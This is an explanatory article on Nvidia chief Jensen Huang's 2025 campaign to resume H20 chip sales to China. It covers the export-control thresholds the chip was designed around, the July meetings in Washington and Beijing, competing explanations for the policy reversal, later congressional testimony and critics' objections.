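# Jensen Huang's July 2025 campaign to resume Nvidia H20 chip sales to China

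## The H20 chip and the April 2025 licence requirement

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government barred Nvidia from shipping it to China without an export licence. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Donald Trump, announced that the US government had promised the licences, and spent a week in Beijing meeting officials and praising Chinese AI firms. Politicians of both parties objected to the reversal, and in August the administration made the sales conditional on 15 percent of the revenue going to the US government.

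Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the best-selling processors for training and running AI models. Other companies manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia reported revenue of $44.1 billion for the three months to 27 April 2025, the quarter in which the H20 restriction began (Nvidia, 2025), and $81.6 billion for the same quarter a year later (Nvidia, 2026).

### Why an AI chip needs a licence

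An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. A licence requirement falls short of a ban because the department may grant the application. But officials review applications to ship the advanced AI chips on its control list to China under a presumption of denial, so exporters should expect to be refused.

The chip controls date from a rule by the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). The bureau cited China's rapid work on exascale supercomputers (machines that perform a billion billion operations a second), China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the use of such systems for faster and more accurate military decisions. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) tightened the rule and listed some of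 the feared uses, including cyber attacks, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons.

Chris McGuire makes a broader competitive argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity generation, leaving computing power as the only basis for the American lead. McGuire opposes loosening the controls, and others would weigh those inputs differently, but the argument explains why the rules focus on chips.

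Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by developing the H800, a chip for China that met the new limits. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described it as a degraded version of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and on 23 October of that year the US government told the company to stop exporting it. By then Chinese firms had bought a significant number of H800s. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

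### How the H20 fits under the October 2023 limits

The 2023 rule judges a chip on two numbers. One is total processing performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS stands for the trillions of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The calculation therefore amounts to multiplying the speed on the specification sheet, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the inputs. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts.

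Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress gives the same figures. Then

148 × 16 = 2,368, and 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The other number is performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop buyers from getting round the first limit by buying a larger number of small chips and combining them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9.

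The rule has an upper and a lower tier, each with two tests, and a data-centre chip that meets any one of the four tests is subject to export controls.

| Test in the October 2023 rule | The H20 (performance 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|
| Upper tier: performance of 4,800 or more | About half the limit |
| Upper tier: performance of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Performance high enough, density too low |
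| Lower tier: performance from 2,400 to below 4,800, with density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Density within the band, performance 32 short |
| Lower tier: performance of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Performance high enough, density 0.3 short |

The third row shows how closely Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the rule. At 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148, the chip would have scored exactly 2,400 and fallen into the lower tier. Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China only after notifying the bureau and waiting out a 25-day review, which the H20 avoided. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two lesser chips by 9 November 2023, about two weeks after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on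 both measures.

The H100 is far over the upper limit. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which is about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. Without sparsity, the H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, in line with the 6.68 that TweakTown reports.

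TweakTown's density figures are also correct when checked, although the site mislabels the unit. Dividing each chip's processing performance by its reported density (2.9 for the H20, 19.4 for the H100) gives an area of a little over 800 square millimetres for both. The H20 is therefore the same size as the H100, but with its computing speed reduced.

### Weak at training, strong at inference

The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. It also dropped a 2022 test of interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips (National Law Review, 2023). Nvidia used both omissions to keep these speeds high in the H20. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100, and its links to other chips run at up to 900 gigabytes a second.

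This matters because the two kinds of AI work, training and inference, place different demands on a chip. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using huge quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token.

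A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for a single user, the H20 must read all the parameters once, which takes about 17.5 milliseconds at 4.0 terabytes a second. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than half a millisecond. The processing units are therefore idle nearly all the time, and making them seven times faster would hardly help. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same data, which makes the H20 just under a fifth faster. This is close to what Patel and colleagues reported before the chip went into mass production, that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 in language-model inference.

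That case favours the H20. As a server answers more users at once, each reading of the parameters serves more tokens, and arithmetic gradually becomes the bottleneck. Training processes thousands of tokens in each batch, so the H100's advantage in raw speed is decisive there. McGuire's general rule is that training requires both high processing performance and high memory bandwidth, while for inference bandwidth is often more important.

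When the bureau set its limits in 2023, training was the main concern. By early 2025, some analysts thought this focus was outdated. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, published in March, argued that the controls concentrated on training hardware and overlooked the growing importance of inference. New "reasoning" models use a lot of computing power for each answer, and the Institute for Progress added that developers now also use inference to improve models, for instance by generating synthetic training data. Whether this made the H20 a danger to US security became the main dispute that summer.

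### The requirement of April 2025

The government imposed the licence requirement on 9 April. Data Center Dynamics recalled earlier reports that Huang had averted new limits by attending a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors signed on 15 April, the company now needed a licence to export the H20, and any other chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would apply indefinitely.

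Officials left the 2023 thresholds unchanged and controlled the H20 by the two properties those thresholds did not cover. According to the Commerce Department, the restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and equivalent products (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Reuters).

According to the filing, the government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one. An end-use rule already restricted sales of chips for supercomputers in China, even chips below the performance thresholds. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision (32-bit) computing power, or 100 petaflops of double-precision (64-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

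Shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, the Institute for Progress estimated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or some 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each, and would have had to spread them over nearly 500 separate clusters to stay legal. The estimate of 2,700 is based on the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format. Using the chip's slower standard 32-bit speed would raise it to about 4,500, which hardly affects the argument. Still, the evidence was circumstantial. The institute conceded that Chinese firms might, in theory, have built no such machine, and Nvidia's filing cites a risk but no finding that a customer had broken the rule.

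### What it cost Nvidia

In the April filing Nvidia warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It booked $4.5 billion in the results it published on 28 May. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the finance chief, Colette Kress, said the write-down came so quickly because the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock and the H20 had no market outside China. She also pointed out that Nvidia had sold the chip for more than a year with the previous administration's approval.

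The lost sales are in addition to that charge. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter when the requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, for a total of about $10.5 billion in under four months.

China accounted for 12.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. Customers stockpiling H20s ahead of the curbs probably inflated that share, yet it was still well below the 20 to 25 percent that McGuire gives for the period before the controls began. Kress told investors that Nvidia expected Chinese demand for AI accelerators to grow to nearly $50 billion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, warned that losing access to that market would "benefit our foreign competitors in China and worldwide."

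## Huang's July 2025 meetings in Washington and Beijing

### The lobbying from April to July

Huang began lobbying before the April restriction existed. Feng and Allyn reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) that he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago in early April. Chip industry insiders widely expected curbs on the H20 at the time, but the article said the administration had dropped the idea. NPR published it on 9 April, the same day the government imposed the licence requirement, so any reprieve the dinner won Nvidia lasted only days.

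Later accounts are often unclear about this order of events. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* lists a meeting with Trump at Mar-a-Lago among Huang's responses to the block. If that meeting was the dinner, it came before the block and is better evidence that access to Trump was not enough to prevent it. Investment pledges did not help at first either. On 14 April, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, and on the same day the government told the company that the H20 requirement would apply indefinitely.

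A July 2025 New York Times article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, described Huang as having turned himself into a "globe-trotting negotiator" after April. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress, charmed reporters in Washington and courted officials in the White House who quietly supported international business despite the president's tough talk on trade with China.

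The travel included Trump's visit to the Gulf states in May, where sales of American AI chips made up much of the business. The congressional appearance was a closed session with the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 1 May. According to Reuters, the subjects included Huawei, the Chinese company whose processors are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Huang could present the H20 there as a way of keeping a rival in check, a more promising argument for that committee than Nvidia's lost revenue.

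Huang's most useful ally was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Times credited Sacks with helping to bring about the reversal. He needed little persuading. By May he was already defending the repeal of a Biden-era rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world, arguing that other countries should build on American technology. Huang therefore had someone inside the White House who could make much the same case in his absence. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of the result to credit to each man.

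### The White House meeting of 10 July

Huang met Trump at the White House on Thursday 10 July, a few days before he was due in China. Very little about their conversation is on the record. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO's China Trip* (2025) reported that people familiar with the meeting declined to describe its agenda, the White House had no immediate comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. Five days later, neither side was discussing it publicly, according to The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025), which called it "very likely" that outsiders would never know exactly how Huang had got his way.

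Two people familiar with the meeting told the Times anonymously that Huang pressed for permission to restart H20 sales. They said he argued that American chips should be the global standard and that Washington was making a grave mistake by leaving the huge Chinese market to China's own chipmakers. Their account, as OODA Loop reproduces it, covers Huang's side of the conversation and does not include a promise from Trump. The link between the meeting and the reversal rests on timing, since Nvidia said "within days" that the administration was changing course.

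Huang left for Beijing with a warning from two senators about whom he should avoid meeting there.

### What Nvidia announced on 14 July

Nvidia published its statement late on 14 July in the United States, when it was already 15 July in Beijing. The first half was a general account of Huang's month, in which Nvidia wrote that he had met Trump and other policymakers in Washington and reaffirmed the company's support for creating jobs, strengthening domestic AI infrastructure and bringing manufacturing back to the United States. Later in the statement, Nvidia gave customers an update on the H20 but did not connect it to the meeting with Trump.

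In the update, Nvidia said it "is filing applications" to sell the H20 again. It said the U.S. government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted" and that the company hoped to start deliveries soon.

On 14 July Nvidia had no licences and was still applying for them. The company did not say which official or department had assured it that they would be granted, or whether the assurance was in writing. It also gave no date, quantity or conditions, and did not say which Chinese buyers the assurance covered.

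The promise of licenses also came unusually early. An exporter normally tells the Commerce Department who will receive the goods, how many, and for what purpose. The department then consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, any of which can object, before it decides. Nvidia was still filing its applications when it was told that "licenses will be granted", which suggests that someone senior had settled the outcome before those departments had a complete set of applications to examine. The early assurance was even more unusual given the usual presumption of denial for advanced chips.

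AMD, whose MI308 chip the government had restricted along with the H20, was more careful than Nvidia. It announced on 15 July that the Commerce Department had told it that its licence applications would move forward for review, and that it planned to resume shipments as licences were approved. It did not claim that the department had promised approval. The two companies may have received different messages, or described the same message differently.

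The Commerce Department did not announce the change of policy. The nearest thing to official confirmation came on 15 July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the change in interviews. His comments showed that the reversal was real, but did not confirm that any particular application would succeed. The department did not issue the first licences until August.

Much of the press coverage left out this gap. The Associated Press report *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) appeared within hours, and its headline presented the sales permission as something Nvidia already had. The $5.5 billion matches the charge Nvidia had warned of in April. No one in government had valued future sales at that amount.

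In the same statement, Nvidia announced another chip for China, the RTX PRO, which it called "fully compliant" and recommended for simulating factories and warehouses. It did not mention needing a licence for that chip. The April licence requirement still applied to the H20, and officials could refuse a licence, delay it or attach terms.

### Huang in Beijing, 15 to 17 July

Nvidia made its announcement during Huang's third visit to China that year. He had last visited in April, two days after Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction. His host then was Ren Hongbin, head of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a state-backed body that courts foreign companies. Huang met Ren again on 15 July. He also told the state broadcaster CCTV that the Chinese market was large, dynamic and innovative, and that American companies needed to put down roots there.

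On 16 July Huang spoke, partly in Mandarin, at the opening of the China International Supply Chain Expo, which Ren's organisation runs. Nvidia was taking part for the first time. He described Chinese open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt, as "a catalyst for global progress", and called the models of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu world-class.

The compliment also served Nvidia's commercial interests. Alibaba and Tencent were among the companies that had reportedly ordered H20s in bulk before the April block. When a Chinese lab releases a model openly, developers in other countries can run it on any hardware they like, so Nvidia gains if the model was designed with its chips in mind. Huang had told reporters in Washington, in remarks that Nvidia included in its statement, that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning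 the chips, software and tools that developers build on. He used different wording for each audience, but he was proposing to both that Chinese developers keep working with Nvidia's products.

Huang also spoke publicly at the expo with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, so it was the kind of customer Nvidia risked losing to Huawei.

Huang's most senior confirmed meeting of the trip was with China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, on 17 July. Public information about the meeting comes from the Chinese side. According to the ministry, Wang said that China would continue opening up to foreign business and that he hoped Nvidia would provide Chinese customers with reliable, high-quality products and services. The ministry said Huang replied that the Chinese market was very attractive and that Nvidia wanted to deepen its cooperation with Chinese partners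 in AI.

Nvidia did not publish its own account of the meeting with Wang, and it neither endorsed nor corrected the ministry's. Its statement of 14 July, issued three days before the meeting, mentions only unnamed "government and industry officials" in Beijing and a discussion of how AI would raise productivity. The ministry's summary may well be accurate, since it is close to what Huang was saying in public all week. But it was also useful to Beijing, which wanted to show during a trade dispute that leading American companies were still committed to China.

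Early Reuters reports also listed Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead negotiator in the trade talks with Washington, among the officials Huang met, but that meeting is unconfirmed for the July trip.

### Why the government changed course

The Times credits Huang with changing Trump's mind, but members of Trump's cabinet gave a different explanation. Lutnick told Reuters on 15 July, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," referring to the supply of rare-earth magnets from China.

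Manufacturers need rare earth metals to make the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China dominates the processing of these metals. In April, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. By early summer, shortages were interrupting car production abroad. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June, where they agreed on a framework for restoring magnet shipments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported Lutnick's version, telling Bloomberg Television that the chip restrictions had been a bargaining tool in both rounds of talks.

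If so, the decision in principle came before Huang's Oval Office meeting. But there are reasons to doubt this. Bessent had told senators in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Asked about the H20 on 18 July, China's commerce ministry said the United States had acted on its own initiative, an odd way to describe a concession China had bargained for. Lutnick also had a motive for bringing up the magnets. Critics were asking what the country had got in return for the H20, and a trade deal was a better answer than a chief executive's visit. He also defended the sales on their merits, saying the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

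Huang told reporters in Beijing that he did not think he had changed Trump's mind. His statement deserves some weight because it went against the flattering story then circulating about him, but it was also prudent. Boasting that he had persuaded the president could have made Trump harder to persuade again, and Huang was speaking in the capital of the country that stood to receive the chips.

The two explanations can both be true. The trade talks gave the administration a reason to trade away or relax some export restrictions, and Huang and Sacks had spent months arguing that it could give up the H20 restriction with little loss. Together, these would explain both the choice of chip and the timing of the announcement, which came a month after the London talks but only four days after the White House meeting. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and records of what Trump, Lutnick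 and Huang told one another could still contradict it.

### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Congress tried to find out more about those contacts on 1 December 2026, when two House committees interviewed Huang behind closed doors. The committees were investigating how Nvidia's chips were reaching China, along with Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that had come under investigation for smuggling the chips. Huang spoke under oath before the chairmen and senior Democrats of both committees, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

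Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two primary contacts in the administration. Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026) that Huang questioned how to define a close relationship with the president, called theirs "respectful", and added, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." Huang could not recall whether he had deleted any text messages he had exchanged with either man.

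Lutnick took part in the London talks, ran the department that issues the licences, and was the official who tied the H20 to the magnets. If he was already one of Huang's main contacts in July 2025, the lobbying and the trade negotiation both went through his office, and it makes less sense to treat them as competing causes.

Huang also described bargaining with Trump in person over the H200, a later and stronger chip that the administration approved for vetted Chinese customers in December 2025. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25. This shows that Trump was willing to settle the terms of chip exports directly with the head of the company seeking them, which lends some support to the Times's picture of the H20 decision,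 though it does not reveal what the two men discussed on 10 July.

Two days after the interview, Huang disclosed at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had telephoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive that autumn. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). By late 2026, the administration was taking a direct interest in who ran Nvidia. It is less clear how close the administration was to Huang in the summer of 2025. Trump was friendly to him by 23 July, when he praised Huang from the stage at an AI event in Washington and joked about having once wanted to break up Nvidia.

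Huang's sworn account has large gaps. He said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the chairmen's count reported in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026). The chairmen complained of his "inability to recall basic facts", and all four lawmakers present told reporters they were dissatisfied.

White House lawyers had also emailed Huang's team beforehand to say that Trump did not plan to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, but they urged Huang to consider how public disclosure might affect foreign policy and national security. Cameron reported that Huang's lawyer told the committees this was guidance and that no one had instructed his client to withhold information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for documents and for testimony from Nvidia's board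 and from senior officials. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

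## What China hawks objected to, and the replies

### The letters of July 2025

Members of Congress objected to Huang's dealings with China long before they questioned him under oath. On 11 July 2025, the day after his White House meeting, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to him about his coming trip to China. Both are China hawks, a label for politicians and analysts of either party who want strict limits on technology sales to China. According to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators press Nvidia CEO over China trip*, they asked Huang not to meet companies that worked with China's military or intelligence services, faced US export restrictions or were suspected of evading them. Business Day's *Nvidia CEO urged to avoid China firms undermining US chip controls* (2025) quotes their concern that the visit "could legitimise companies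 that co-operate closely with the Chinese military".

After Nvidia announced the H20's return, critics wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick instead. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, sent him a letter on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Moolenaar had supported the April restriction but did not ask Lutnick to restore it. He asked for a briefing by 8 August on how the department would judge applications, how many H20s it expected to go to China and to whom, what had changed since April, and how it would keep the chips from the Chinese military. He also proposed replacing fixed limits with "a floating technical benchmark" set slightly above the best Chinese chips.

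Three more letters followed on 27 and 28 July, all urging Lutnick to reverse course:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House China and Foreign Affairs committees, wrote mainly about the use of export controls in trade talks. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) published their letter.
- Five Senate Democrats signed the second: Mark Warner, Chuck Schumer, Jack Reed, Chris Coons and Warren. Senator Mark Warner's office's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025) gives their main complaint, an "abrupt departure" from the administration's position in April. They also opposed its support for spreading American open-weight models, which anyone can download, as Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025) reported.
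- Twenty former officials and policy analysts signed the third, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency.

Moolenaar and the former officials both cite *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress paper from April, so their letters are not independent on the technical points. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the paper, was also among the twenty signatories.

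### The H20 against Huawei's chips

Lutnick defended the sales by comparing the H20 with the chips Americans can buy. Moolenaar called this "the wrong comparison" and instead compared the H20 with chips that Chinese firms could get at home in useful numbers. He wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything" Huawei and its Chinese peers could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. According to Krishnamoorthi and Meeks, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said nearly the opposite, that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip".

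The specifications do not fully support either man.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025 | about 12,600 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, early 2026 | about 8,000 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 4.0 | 144 |

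The 910C's processing figure is calculated from McGuire's estimate that the chip has 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H200. The other Huawei numbers are specifications from the research institute Epoch AI or are calculated from them.

In July 2025 China's leading AI chip was Huawei's 910C. On paper it had more than five times the H20's processing performance, so Moolenaar's claim that the H20 was better than anything China made was too sweeping. But the H20 had a quarter more memory bandwidth, which gives it an advantage when a model is writing answers for a few users at a time.

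Results from actual use favour the H20 by a wider margin. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. The Institute for Progress gives the same percentage for inference and puts the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the H100. Together, these figures would make the H20 roughly twice as fast as the 910C at inference, though the estimate is rough because it combines separate tests. If the 60 percent figure also held for training, the 910C would be about four times as fast as the H20 at training. Calling the chips "equivalent" therefore overstated the 910C's performance on inference and understated it on training.

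Huawei's next chip, the 950PR, had less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, and memory bandwidth is a strength of the H20. Epoch AI believes Huawei used slower memory because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. The 950DT would match the H20's bandwidth, but more than two years after the H20 went into mass production.

### How many chips Huawei could make

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei the Chinese market, and that Huawei would use the revenue to expand and compete abroad. His argument did not depend on Huawei's chips being as good as Nvidia's.

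Nvidia made a similar case in a report it gave the administration in 2025. The company warned that without Nvidia in China "Huawei production and sales will soar", according to The Wire China, which reviewed the document. Nvidia relied on estimates by think tanks, consultants and Wall Street firms for the report and did no modelling of its own.

Moolenaar answered that Huawei could not fill the orders. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, though most other estimates are higher.

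| Estimate of Huawei's AI chip output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | about 200,000 | none given |
| Nvidia's report, per The Wire China | 1 million (sales) | no yearly total given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

If Epoch AI is right, Kessler's figure was a quarter of the true one and Nvidia's was much closer. If all 800,000 of those Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would have had over three times the total processing performance of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered before April, but only half the total memory bandwidth. On Kessler's figure, the H20s would have had more of both, with eight times the bandwidth. Moolenaar's case looks weaker now than it did on the government's estimate at the time, though it still holds on bandwidth.

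Huawei also depended heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these components, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power of the chips it makes could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Lennart Heim, an independent chip policy researcher, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself.

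SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about China's factories and projected that they could make enough processor dies for a large domestic market. But a die needs memory to become a usable chip, and according to McGuire, SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China can make only the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips a year from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

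Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's will provide as much as 23 million. This estimate gives little support to the warning in Nvidia's report that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

Sacks's argument is weak over a year or two, since Huawei was short of memory rather than customers. It is harder to dismiss over a decade, because a protected home market gives Huawei and its suppliers a reason to build factories they might not otherwise risk building. Heim, who criticised Nvidia's use of the numbers, also said there are good arguments against export controls. But Washington had already barred Nvidia's better chips from China, so Chinese firms had much of the incentive to build factories whatever happened to the H20.

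### Inference and the "fourth best" chip

In his best-known remarks, on CNBC on 15 July, Lutnick said the United States did not sell China its best, second best or even third best chips, and that "fourth best is where we've come out" (quoted in Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). That ranking is reasonable for processing power, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

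The twenty former officials emphasized this point. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and predicted that Chinese labs would build their next generation of leading models on it. They argued that recent gains had come from reasoning models, which rely heavily on inference.

Anton Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, gave a more careful defence than Lutnick's. He called the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development" because a country that could import only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. The United States had until then tried to stop China from building such models while accepting its wider economic growth. He argued that Beijing would see a ban on inference chips as a sign that this aim had changed.

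Leicht's line has a problem because developers also use inference to improve models, as the Institute for Progress pointed out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that worked. Producing those attempts is inference, so a chip that is good at inference also helps build the model. The H20 is still a poor choice for the rest of training.

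Moolenaar gave two examples of H20s being used to develop AI models. He wrote that they had "directly enabled" DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, citing his committee's own April report, and that Tencent had reportedly used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. The Tencent claim comes from a paper by the Institute for Progress, which is more certain in its summary than in its full discussion. The summary states as fact that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls". The full discussion says that Tencent "may have used" H20s to train Hunyuan-Large and had probably built such a supercomputer. The institute calculated that a cluster below the legal limit would have needed at least four months to train the model. But it also says that DeepSeek took four months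 to train a model of similar size, so the calculation does not rule out a legal cluster.

### Military use

Before leaving for Beijing, Huang said in an interview that China's military "simply can't rely on" American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time (Particle.news, *Nvidia's Huang Prepares for Beijing Briefing as US Senators Warn*). The April restriction had just shown that Washington could do this.

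Still, an army can use a product without depending on it. An H20 in a Chinese data centre keeps working after sales stop, and a commander who would never put one in a missile might use it to analyse satellite images. The former officials wrote that under China's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" the armed forces quickly adapt commercial technology, and that the H20 would support autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions.

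Their evidence was indirect. They quoted a State Department assessment that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but they cited no case of the military using an H20. It is also unclear how much a ban would have reduced the military's own access to chips. Even the 200,000 Huawei chips in Kessler's estimate would meet much of the military's need if it had first claim on them. A ban would probably have hurt the military mostly by slowing the civilian companies whose models it might use.

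Huang sounded less sure in December 2026. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked him about companies that rent out Nvidia's computing power, including to customers who may have links to China's military. Mollman and Feldman reported that Huang said those users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end user was "a real problem for the world, for us". This is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2025, because Nvidia cannot tell whether soldiers are using its chips if it cannot identify the users.

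### Factory capacity

The former officials also argued that every new H20 would be made in place of a better chip for American buyers. H20s use many of the same components, production lines and packaging plants as Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation at the time, which had reportedly sold out until late 2025. The Institute for Progress had made the same point in April, citing Huang's statement that manufacturing capacity was the real constraint.

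The objection that making H20s takes factory capacity away from American customers is persuasive for new production. An H20 uses about as much silicon as an H100 but delivers less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed, so making one is a poor use of scarce factory time if an American customer is waiting. The objection does not apply to the H20s Nvidia had already made and could not sell elsewhere.

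The letter's signatories cited research suggesting that projected American data-centre demand would need 90 percent of the world's chip supply through 2030, but the researchers had presented that figure as a reason to doubt the demand projections. Nvidia generally responds to complaints about supply by saying that it sells "the first, best and most of our technology to America", as a spokesperson told The Wire China in 2026. The reply describes who gets priority but doesn't address whether Americans would have received more chips if China had received none.

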